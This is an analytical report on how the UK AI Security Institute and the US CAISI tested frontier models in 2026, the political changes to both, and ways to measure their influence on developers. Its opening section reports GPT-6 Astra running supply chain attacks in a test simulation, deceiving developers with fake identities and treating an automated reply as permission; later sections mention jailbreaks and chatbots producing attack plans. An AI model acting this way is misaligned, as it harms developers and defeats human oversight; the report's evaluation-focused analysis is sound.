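The best evidence that the institute learns things for itself is its test of GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in September 2026. The institute built a simulation, with fictional people and projects, in which the agent could attack the software supply chain (the shared code that other programs depend on), much as Mythos 5 had tried to do in July.

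Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created false identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts that disputed accurate security reviews. When the institute rewrote the instructions to specify that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still did this, but less often.

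Unlike the two older models, Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A test that recorded only whether the model asked for permission would have made Astra look like the safest of the three.

Taken alone, OpenAI's own figures suggested instead that Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation covering 54,218 tasks, OpenAI's monitors flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra 34 times, compared with 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Socket sells software that protects against supply chain attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

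Both results can be right. OpenAI's total covers many tasks, and serious misbehaviour was rare in them. The institute chose one situation in which an earlier model had behaved badly, and switched off the filters that OpenAI relies on to prevent such behaviour. Its result is therefore a poor guide to how often a customer's copy of Astra would attack anyone, but much better evidence of what the model may do when a hard task gives it a reason to break the rules.

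The institute said the main limitation was the model's awareness of the simulation. Astra may have attacked more freely because it suspected that nothing was real, or it may have behaved better because it suspected it was being tested. In the July incident, Mythos 5 behaved similarly on the live internet, which makes the result harder to dismiss as an artefact of the simulation, but Mythos 5 is a different company's model.

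OpenAI had not claimed that its tests were conclusive. On 9 September, nearly three weeks before the institute published its results, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It may have known about the British results by then, or have run similar tests privately. The published record shows only that the government had its own evidence about how the model behaved.

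With other models, the institute's findings added less to what the developers had already disclosed. The public learned from OpenAI's system card, not from the institute, that British testers had broken GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. The institute largely confirmed Anthropic's claim of a jump in hacking ability for Mythos Preview, though it used tests it had also run on rival models.

By the time of Raconteur's profile, *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, the institute had tested 22 models without naming them and had published only two detailed evaluations. Officials may therefore know much more than the public comparisons suggest, but outsiders cannot check how much of that knowledge the companies had already given them.

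### From test results to British decisions

The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that the institute's findings inform policy decisions and feed into its work with national security partners. The clearest examples are in cyber security.

On 15 April 2026, eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the technology secretary and the security minister told business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that a new generation of models was becoming capable of work that had previously required rare expertise. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) linked the letter both to Anthropic's announcement and to recent analysis by the institute's parent department. The letter does not prove that the institute changed anything, because the announcement could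 have prompted it without any government tests.

The institute's influence is easier to see in a letter that Ofcom, the communications regulator, sent to operators of essential services the following week. Ofcom cited the institute's evaluation by name and called Mythos "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities than any model the institute had previously assessed. This description was calmer than most of the press coverage, and Ofcom could not have got it from Anthropic.

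By June the government was also testing frontier models for its own defence. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes this work, which their joint centre leads. It cites the institute's finding that models were quickly getting better at hacking, but notes that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real conditions. Officials made sensible use of the institute's expertise by accepting its measurements and then investigating what the simulations could not show.

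The December results led to more specific advice. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, told organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to fix vulnerabilities in exposed systems within hours instead of days. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks by themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reported his warning that the tests did not prove AI could reliably defeat any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team.

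Haigh also used the institute's research to estimate how long defenders have. He wrote that the institute had found open-weight models to be four to six months behind the leading closed ones at hacking, so abilities like Astra's would probably be openly available during 2027. This is the most direct published link between a finding and a government's advice, but the forecast is less certain than it sounds. In an earlier comparison of open and closed models, the AI Security Institute had cautioned that the gap it measured did not predict whether open models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

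Haigh acknowledged that none of his recommendations was new. Long before these models existed, security agencies were advising organisations to patch quickly, protect administrators' accounts and keep backups. The institute gave organisations a reason to act urgently and some evidence about timing, but no new defence. Knowing that attacks are getting easier does not by itself protect a government's systems. While officials were publishing the advice, an attack that press reports described as AI-powered had already kept some of the Department for Work and Pensions' online services down for days.

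According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, the institute had also shared its December results with the prime minister when he said, the day before their publication, that it was time to draw a clear line to keep AI under human control. He may well have used the results, but he would probably have spoken about AI that week anyway, since the King had called a summit on AI safety for that Friday.

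Parliament has mostly used the institute's work to ask questions. MPs on the business committee used the institute's difficulties with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's models to challenge Narayan in July, and in their November report they called for legal powers to obtain models. The institute's findings had not led to a law by then. The decisions traceable to its tests are mostly warnings and advice, which are easy for ministers to issue and which companies can ignore.

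### Why CAISI had less influence in Washington

CAISI's expertise seems to have had little influence in June 2026, when the American government restricted Anthropic's models. Transformer's comparison with Britain suggests that connections matter more than skill. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in September 2025, and the NCSC, which uses the institute's findings, is part of GCHQ. CAISI is several layers down in a standards agency, in a department whose main mission is economic growth. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that it would be good for the United States "to be able to do stuff that UK AISI does".

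The comparison makes Britain look somewhat better than it should. British officials used their institute's results to write letters and guidance that ministers, regulators and security agencies broadly agreed on. The US government was deciding whether to switch off a leading company's product, a decision that involved a great deal of money and rivalry. The British government has not faced such a decision, so nobody knows whether its experts would have had more say than the American ones.

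American officials may still use CAISI's skills in other ways. Transformer reported that CAISI was expected to play a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards for testing models that the White House was then preparing. In July, CAISI and the British institute jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading American models at hacking. That finding is useful to an administration worried about Chinese competition.

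## Whether governments kept the institutes to their original work

Assessing Chinese models was not among the tasks the Department of Commerce set for the American institute in 2023. Critics see changes like this as proof that governments can easily redirect an institute that no statute protects. Supporters answer that the testers continued much the same work under new names. A redirection could change developers' conduct by ending testing they had been acting on, or by giving them less reason to act on later findings.

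### Britain's change from safety to security

In the founding paper of November 2023, ministers asked the British institute to evaluate AI abilities that people could use to cause harm, effects on society such as biased outputs and discrimination, the security of AI systems, and the risk of humans losing control of them.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also got a new team on criminal misuse, to work jointly with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

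Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus had been on security from the start. Its original remit was broader, but its testing in the first year was mostly about security, with hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomy and safeguards as the main areas. Ministers explicitly cut bias from the scope, which deeply concerned Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute. People who worry about discriminatory AI in hiring or policing lost a possible ally. But the cut probably made little difference to how OpenAI and Anthropic treat their models, because neither has publicly credited the institute with a finding about bias.

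Some of the institute's continuing work has little to do with security in the ordinary sense. Seven months after the change, its testers were looking for signs of misalignment in Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also paid for outside research on alignment and went on studying how chatbots change people's beliefs. In May 2025, under its new name, the institute began months of test attacks on OpenAI's biological safeguards, the best-documented case of a developer strengthening its defences with government help. The emphasis on security may have made the institute's funding easier to defend in the June 2025 Spending Review, but no public evidence shows that it did.

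### From safety institute to CAISI

The American change in June 2025 went further. In its announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the Commerce Department complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's current mission, which keeps the priorities of 2025. The mission omits the word "safety" and the 2023 task of developing standards for authenticating AI-generated content. It still includes voluntary agreements with developers and tests for dangerous abilities, but the newer tasks are mostly about foreign competition. Staff are to assess the systems of "adversaries", look for backdoors and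 covert foreign influence in them, and help the United States dominate international standards.

CAISI kept finding weaknesses in American products under its new remit. OpenAI's one-day repair of ChatGPT Agent, the clearest American success, came after the renaming. CAISI is supposed to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", a description that fits account hijacking well but fits less well with dangers nobody has demonstrated yet, such as a model that resists human control. Staff still have some freedom to study such behaviour, since the center's research blog has covered how AI agents cheat on evaluations.

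### The evaluations of Chinese models

At the end of September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American models tested complied with 8%. The testers also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, which has little to do with the dangers the institute was founded to study.

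According to NIST, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It next evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released on 16 June. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The model's overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. That puts GLM-5.2 about six months behind in overall ability and four months behind in hacking.

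The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but NIST (2026) cautioned that users who run a model themselves can get around its safeguards. The same month, CAISI and the British institute tested Kimi K3 together.

This work is useful because attackers can download these models, so governments need to know how good the models are at hacking. But it puts no pressure on the American companies whose conduct is in dispute. If anything, a government report that ranks a Chinese rival below American models helps those companies sell. The work also takes staff time. CAISI finished the GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model came out, which is quick for an organisation of a few dozen people, but nobody outside CAISI knows how many of them worked on it or what other work they put aside.

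### The White House steps in

The White House began to intervene directly in April 2026, when it asked Collin Burns to resign as CAISI's director. His departure is undisputed, but the claim that it stemmed from the feud with Anthropic comes from unnamed officials cited in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times.

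The next month, the Commerce Department removed CAISI's announcement of its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation, Transformer reported. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal. There is no report that the agreements ended, and the removal is weak evidence that they did.

The Hindustan Times, again citing unnamed sources, reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the president's order on testing. Some officials were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was "working closely together", but her published statement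 neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

Chris Fall, who had replaced Burns, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed the resignation to Reuters, according to TechNews (2026, *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數*). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

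The second renaming, in autumn 2026, was much less significant than the first. On 29 September President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" across the government, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). It directed agencies to use "super intelligence" in their communications and "non-statutory documents" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). CAISI became CAISSI, but its listed priorities stayed the same.

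On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists its leaders as director of national intelligence Jay Clayton and officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. None of the four came from CAISSI. The Force was to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and the Pentagon's Emil Michael showed that the administration was framing model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

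On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, head of its science office. According to CNA, the report cited one unnamed White House official, who blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage the center six months earlier. If that is right, the White House had a share in running CAISI from about the time Burns left.

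In November, two former officials told the Associated Press about informal reporting to a White House office. Their account is consistent with the October report but does not confirm that anyone had moved.

The table separates what the government has confirmed or published from what depends on unnamed sources.

| Date | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI, with new priorities | Official |
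| From September 2025 | CAISI publishes evaluations of Chinese models | Official |
| April 2026 | Burns leaves within days | Departure undisputed; reason from unnamed officials |
| May 2026 | Announcement of three testing agreements disappears | Removal reported by Transformer; White House's part from unnamed sources |
| June 2026 | Instruction to stop publishing assessments | Unnamed sources |
| July 2026 | Fall resigns | Confirmed by the Commerce Department |
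| Autumn 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI | Official |
| October 2026 | Plan to move three senior officials to the White House | One unnamed White House official |
| November 2026 | Staff asked to report informally to the White House | Two unnamed former officials |

The official steps changed the center's name, priorities and leadership. There is weaker evidence that the White House controls what the center says and whom it answers to. Several news organisations reported this separately, though, and the government has not publicly denied it.

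### How much CAISI stopped publishing

The halt on publication was narrower than some accounts suggest. Associated Press wrote in November that CAISSI had "stopped publishing its research", but the GLM-5.2 assessment came out on 17 July, more than a month after the reported instruction, and in October CAISSI helped publish practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation.

Both publications would be consistent with the instruction if it covered only American models or if officials approved exceptions, but officials have confirmed neither explanation. That summer, the public could read CAISI's assessment of a Chinese model but not its assessment of Fable 5, which CAISI's own department had just taken off the market.

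The Associated Press reported that Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, five Democratic senators also asked the administration on 3 August to explain its policy on restricting models, which they called a "black-box" process. They wanted a public framework set out in law.

In September, after the non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act, the administration agreed to produce documents on its voluntary testing framework. It later declined to hand over key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. CAISI has a role in the framework, so the refusal also keeps part of the center's current work secret.

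### The defence

The best argument for the American institute is that it kept testing. Two sources familiar with its work told Transformer that it was continuing the model testing and research it had done since the Biden administration. The Journal's sources for the publication halt also said that internal evaluations continued. Anthropic independently reported in June 2026 that CAISI's researchers had tested both sets of Fable 5 safeguards.

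More companies also joined, signing three new agreements in May 2026. Developers would probably have been reluctant to sign if they had seen the institute as a political tool, though they may also have wanted to please an administration that could hurt them.

Developers also lobbied for the center. OpenAI talked with administration officials about the importance of preserving CAISI's power, and in June it published a policy blueprint calling for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that CAISI could do sophisticated testing and had relationships with the leading companies.

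OpenAI may support CAISI because it values the testers' skill, as its account of the ChatGPT Agent repair suggests. But in June the realistic alternative to CAISI was a process run by security officials, and AI analysts told the Journal that developers might have to change their release plans if those officials considered a model risky. A company that wants to launch on schedule would prefer a skilled civilian team with no power to block a release. OpenAI's lobbying is therefore good evidence that CAISI was useful, but not that it was demanding.

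A security focus may also have saved the American institute from closure. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the Biden executive order that had given the institute its original duties, and if it had not been renamed, it would probably have been closed. By summer 2026 it had support from both parties. The House science committee had unanimously advanced a bill to write CAISI into law with $20 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thought the center would eventually need closer to $100 million, and Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told him that it could "certainly benefit from more resources".

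Obernolte cited the attack on Hugging Face when arguing for the money, which supports the view that the threat of hacking persuades politicians when appeals to "safety" might not. But by November the center had not yet received more regular funding, despite the goodwill.

The lack of a statute also explains why the White House could intervene so easily. Transformer argued that writing CAISI into law would help protect it from political influence. This would only partly protect it, since an administration could still choose a compliant director. But if Congress required the center to publish, officials would have to break the law to silence it, or at least justify their actions in court.

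### What the changes did to developers' incentives

An institute can influence a company without publishing anything, as CAISI did with its private report on ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI had good reason to fix flaws that endangered its own customers, so a ban on publishing findings like these probably makes little difference.

The power to publish matters more when a repair is expensive or would delay a launch. Suppose CAISI finds a universal jailbreak a week before release and the developer decides to go ahead with a partial fix. The developer could ignore the finding without public consequences if CAISI had no power to publish it, but if CAISI can publish, the developer has to consider how its decision will look to customers, journalists and rival companies. The possibility of publication can therefore influence a company even when no report appears.

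The halt also lets developers describe CAISI's findings in their own words, as Anthropic did with the verdict on Fable 5's safeguards. The British institute could still publish its own unflattering results on GPT-6 Astra that September.

Removing the announcement of the three agreements probably had a smaller effect of the same kind. A company that publicly promises to let the government test its models risks some embarrassment if it stops, but without an official list of participants, outsiders may not notice that it has.

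Losing its public voice would matter less if CAISI had more influence inside the government. After the Fable 5 order, a developer has good reason to fear a bad test result that reaches the right official. But political advisers seem to have settled that dispute, which gives companies a reason to focus their efforts on them. The five senators worried that developers might also be "overcorrecting" because they could not predict what the government would do. That could make developers more cautious, but their caution would depend more on politics in Washington than on the testers' findings.

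Moving CAISI's senior officials to the White House could fix part of this problem, because developers would probably take a warning more seriously from someone who worked for Cairncross. But critics told the Associated Press that findings could be altered or muted to suit the technology industry, and the center would have little protection from that if its managers also decided policy.

Developers might also become less willing to cooperate. A company in conflict with the administration could hesitate to give a helpful-only model to a team that answers to the White House. Anthropic does not seem to have held back so far. It renegotiated its agreement with CAISI around the time of Burns's removal, and later promised the government earlier access to its models. But it made that promise on the day the Commerce Department lifted its export controls, when refusing would have been difficult.

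## Which records and comparisons could settle the question

Most of the evidence that would settle the dispute over the institutes probably already exists in the institutes' and developers' files. Outsiders could learn much from it without seeing dangerous methods or trade secrets. If the files stay confidential, researchers can still compare models that an institute tested with models that it did not.

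### The records that would decide most

| Record | Who holds it | What it would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Dated findings sent to the developer | Institute and developer | What the testers found, and whether a fix came before or after |
| The developer's replies, and its own log of known weaknesses | Developer; the institute has the replies | Whether the company already knew, and what it chose not to fix |
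| Retests of the released version | Institute or a private evaluator, if either retested | Whether the fix worked |
| Release plans before and after testing | Developer | Whether the date, the customers or the safeguards changed |

The institute would have to publish a complete list of its findings, or at least a complete count. Narayan told Parliament that the findings "lead to tangible changes to AI models before deployment", which would be true even if developers acted on one finding in twenty. Without naming any company, the institute could publish how many serious weaknesses it reported in a year and how many of them developers fixed before launch, after launch or never. If developers had fixed 50 out of 60 before launch, the totals would strongly support the minister's claim, but if they had fixed 8, the totals would show only that such changes sometimes happen.

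The replies would be most useful for judging what a company would have done without the institute. The institute would deserve little credit if the company answered that it had known of the weakness for a month and had scheduled a fix, but a lot if the company's engineers asked how the testers had found it. The Future of Life Institute reports that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings so that the company could reproduce them and compare them with its own investigations. Anthropic did this for early snapshots and the final version, so it probably has a file comparing the two sets of findings.

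Full transcripts of the tests may be scarcer. Anthropic's outside testers use settings that prevent the company from storing what they send, and Google and xAI said they kept neither prompts nor answers. This protects the testers' methods, but an institute may then hold the only full record of a test. If it deletes the transcripts, nobody can check later whether a jailbreak was as serious as the testers thought.

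Release plans are the hardest records to get, but in future tests the developer could write down the planned launch date, intended customers and safeguards when testing starts, and give the institute a copy. Both would publish the note a year after launch. Readers could then check whether the launch date had changed, though a change would not prove that the institute caused it.

### Ways to get them published

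Retests are the easiest to publish. According to the Future of Life Institute, outside testers of GPT-5 may publish without OpenAI's approval once the model is released, if they test the public version. The government institutes may have different terms, but the British one has published unflattering results about OpenAI's models, so it could presumably publish a retest too.

System cards could cover the findings and fixes if developers agreed on a standard entry for each serious weakness that an outsider reports. The entry would give the dates of the report and the fix, and say who retested it. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 included most of this information but no dates. Developers would still write the cards, so an institute would need the right to publish a correction.

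Parliament has asked for such information and received little. In January 2026 a parliamentarian noted that the British institute had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether it had received equivalent access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on such matters because of commercial and security sensitivities. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked him in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* how confident the government was that developers' own pre-release tests were robust. She asked for a reply by 18 September and said she intended to publish it.

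The business committee even had trouble arranging a meeting. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a request and had then proposed a date when MPs would be away. The institute did appear on 13 October. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), MPs first heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, including about how they work with the institute, and finally questioned the institute and senior officials.

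The committee had published some possible questions for the companies beforehand, in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), mostly about what the law should require, such as whether testing should be mandatory. MPs could get better evidence for this dispute with narrower questions, asking each company which of the institute's findings remained unfixed on launch day and whether it moved any launch date after the institute reported. They could take the answers in private and publish only the totals.

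The November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee relied on hearings and written evidence. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that developers told MPs they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether it has met it. The committee also warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". Its summary gives no count of these disagreements, which would be the most informative cases because, when an institute and a company agree, the company might well have done the same thing alone. The committee has described its report as the first of a series, so it could still ask for evidence of such disagreements.

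Freedom of information requests work better for dates and totals than for methods. British law lets officials withhold information that would harm commercial interests or national security, though they normally have to weigh the public interest in releasing it. In the United States, the administration has declined to hand over key documents on its testing framework, despite a lawsuit. A request for the number of reports sent to developers in 2024 gives officials fewer reasons to refuse than a request for the reports themselves.

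The case for secrecy also weakens over time. A planned launch date is useful to rivals in the month before the launch but of almost no use to them two years later. Software security has a precedent for delayed publication. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. An AI institute could not safely publish a working universal jailbreak on that schedule, because the same method might work on the next model, but it could publish the date it reported the jailbreak and what the developer did about it.

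### What auditors and researchers have examined

No published audit or academic study appears to have measured what either institute changed at a developer. Wang and colleagues scored companies on the White House commitments, and the Future of Life Institute publishes an index, but both grade companies on what they disclose. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute judged that the British institute's approach was failing to provide appropriate assurance that AI systems were safe, and recommended statutory powers. That early judgement was about the testing method and did not measure its effects.

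Public auditors, such as Britain's National Audit Office (NAO), could read the institutes' own files. The NAO's *Science and innovation* page lists a July 2026 audit of the accounts of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the British institute's former parent department. That kind of audit checks whether a department reported its spending properly. The NAO examines what spending achieved in separate value-for-money studies, and one on the institute could count its findings, the fixes that followed and the retests.

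The US Commerce Department's inspector general has already audited NIST, CAISI's parent agency, and found that it had mismanaged another programme, FedScoop reported. GAO, the congressional auditor, examined federal AI requirements and advisory groups between November 2024 and September 2025. It interviewed officials, including some at the Commerce Department. The White House budget and science offices declined to meet its staff, though the science office sent written comments. An auditor investigating why the administration stopped CAISI's publications would have to question some of the same people.

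GAO has since tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without the developers' knowledge, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). It released its report on 18 November 2026. Investigators chose the four using survey and web traffic data, and randomly assigned two to planning a bomb attack and two to planning an attack on the electricity grid, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). All four resisted some requests at first, but all four supplied usable information within 12 hours. GAO asked experts to check the plans and called them largely viable, though it found mistakes, including inaccurate maps.

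The public record on the institutes mostly lacks outsiders like GAO's investigators, who have no partnership with the developers to protect. But the investigators did not ask what CAISI had done for any of these products. Their result shows that years of government and private testing had not made the four chatbots hard to misuse for these two purposes, but it can't show how easy they would have been to misuse without that testing. The institutes also have not concentrated on bombs or physical attacks on the grid.

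The companies' replies are also a small example of the records that outsiders need. Anthropic asked for more detail to reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reported that OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses on GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, and said that it generally refused more and offered safer alternatives. GAO did not verify OpenAI's account. A replay is also an easy test to pass, because attackers facing a new model will change their prompts.

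### Why silence about delays proves little

Critics rightly observe that nobody has announced a launch delayed by an institute's findings. How strongly this suggests that no such delays happened depends on how often tests cause delays and how often the public learns of them.

As an invented example, suppose an institute runs 40 tests, not far from the British institute's real total of more than 30 models tested. If 5% of tests cause a delay and 20% of delays become public, the institute would cause two delays on average. Each test would have a 1% chance (0.05 × 0.20) of leading to a publicly known delay, so the chance that the public hears of none is 0.99 to the power 40, or about 67%.

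If 25% of tests cause a delay and half of delays become public, the chance that any one test leads to a publicly known delay rises to 12.5%. The chance of hearing of no delays across 40 tests then falls to 0.875 to the power 40, about 0.5%. The table shows two more combinations.

| Tests that cause a delay | Delays that become public | Average number of delays in 40 tests | Chance that the public hears of none |
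|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 2 | 67% |
| 25% | 50% | 10 | 0.5% |
| 25% | 5% | 10 | 60% |
| 5% | 100% | 2 | 13% |

If an institute never causes delays, silence is certain. Silence is about 200 times likelier under "never" than under the second row, so it is strong evidence against frequent delays that often leak. But it is only about 1.5 times likelier under "never" than under the first row, so it does not settle which of those two is true. Somebody who thought them equally likely should move to roughly 60% for "never".

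The third row shows that a lack of publicly known delays doesn't prove there were none. If companies hid delays well enough, an institute could delay ten launches and there would still be a better than even chance that none of the delays became public. If one delay in five became public, even a delay rate of 36% would result in no publicly known delays one time in twenty.

These calculations assume that the outcome of one test does not affect the chances in another, but real disclosures come from a few companies with settled habits. Suppose that four developers have ten tests each, and that each developer is equally likely to announce every delay or none. With delays in 25% of tests, the chance that a given developer announces nothing is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 to the power 10, or about 53%. The chance that all four announce nothing is about 8%. The average disclosure rate is the same as in the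 second row, but silence is 16 times more likely, so it is weaker evidence.

The calculation leaves the most room for the possibility of many short delays, which are the easiest to hide. An absence of reported delays would be informative if developers told the institute about every delay its findings caused and the institute published the annual total. A count of zero after 40 tests would then be good evidence that fewer than about 7% of tests lead to a delay.

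### Models released while British testers had no access

Researchers could treat the interruption to British access in autumn 2026 as a natural experiment. The untested models are Claude Mythos 5.1 and, reportedly, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Researchers could compare them with models that the British institute tested earlier, such as Fable 5, and with those it tested after access returned in October.

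The best outcome to measure is the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak in the version on sale. One team would have to attack every model with the same tools and time limit. If British testing strengthens safeguards, models released during the interruption should take less time to jailbreak than those released before or after it. Including both earlier and later models is important because safeguards and attackers' tools improve over time. A steady trend would put the untested models' times between those of the earlier and later models, not below both.

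Suppose the team ranks twelve models, four from each period. If the ranking were random, there would be a 1 in 495 chance that the four untested models from the interruption would be the four weakest. There would be a 33 in 495 chance, or about 7%, that at least three of them would be among the weakest four. A perfect result would therefore be persuasive, but if even one model were out of place, luck would still be a plausible explanation.

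A more direct test needs only one model. After access returned, the institute could attack Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol, which customers were already using. It could then report what it found and repeat the attack every day. If an attack that had worked for weeks stopped working two days after the report, coincidence would be unlikely. The institute would have to publish the date of the report and the date the attack stopped working, and let someone else repeat the attack.

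The wider comparison could measure only what British testers added, because American agencies had probably tested the withheld models. Repairs also carry over from one model to the next. If the institute's work on earlier Claude models led Anthropic to redesign its classifiers, Opus 5.5 would have benefited too, and a gap of a few weeks might not show up in the results. Finding no difference would therefore be weak evidence that the institute is useless.

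The government does not list the models that the institute receives, so it is unclear which models belong in which group. The interruption also began on different dates for different companies. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra, which came out two days after Mythos 5.1, a model it did not test. Any difference between those two models could be due to differences between OpenAI and Anthropic rather than to the testing.

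Anthropic did not tell the institute why it had withheld Mythos 5.1, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. If the reason was something about the model's abilities, Mythos 5.1 would differ from the other models in more than the missing test. It also went only to approved partners, so an independent team could not attack it without Anthropic's permission.

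### Early and late signers of the American agreements

If the agreements with the American institute changed conduct, the companies that signed in May 2026 (Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) should have improved more after that date than the 2024 signers, OpenAI and Anthropic, did over the same months. This comparison, called a difference-in-differences design, assumes that the two groups would have improved at the same pace without the new agreements, though they may have started at different levels.

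Two other useful measures here would be the hours experts need to find a universal jailbreak and the number of serious findings each company fixed before launch. An example with invented numbers shows why the scale must be chosen carefully.

| | Before May 2026 | A year later | Change in hours | Change as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 signers | 4 hours | 8 hours | +4 | 2 times |
| 2026 signers | 1 hour | 4 hours | +3 | 4 times |

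The late signers improved less when measured in hours, which would suggest that the agreements did nothing or even caused harm, but twice as much when measured as a multiple, which would suggest that the agreements worked. Multiples are probably the better choice because published jailbreak times range from ten minutes to more than seven hours, but the researcher should choose the measure before seeing the results.

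The early signers are a poor control group because the government had renegotiated their agreements too. If the new terms led to more testing of those two companies' models, both groups changed at once and the comparison would understate the effect. Anthropic also added a classifier to Fable 5 in June 2026 because of the export controls, which were unrelated to either agreement.

The late signers also had earlier experience with outside testing. The British institute had tested Gemini 3 before its release, and Microsoft's red team had tested GPT-5 for OpenAI. In June, the White House reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, so the late signers may have joined a weaker arrangement than the one OpenAI and Anthropic had in 2024. With only five companies to compare, a change of management or strategy at one firm could produce the whole result.

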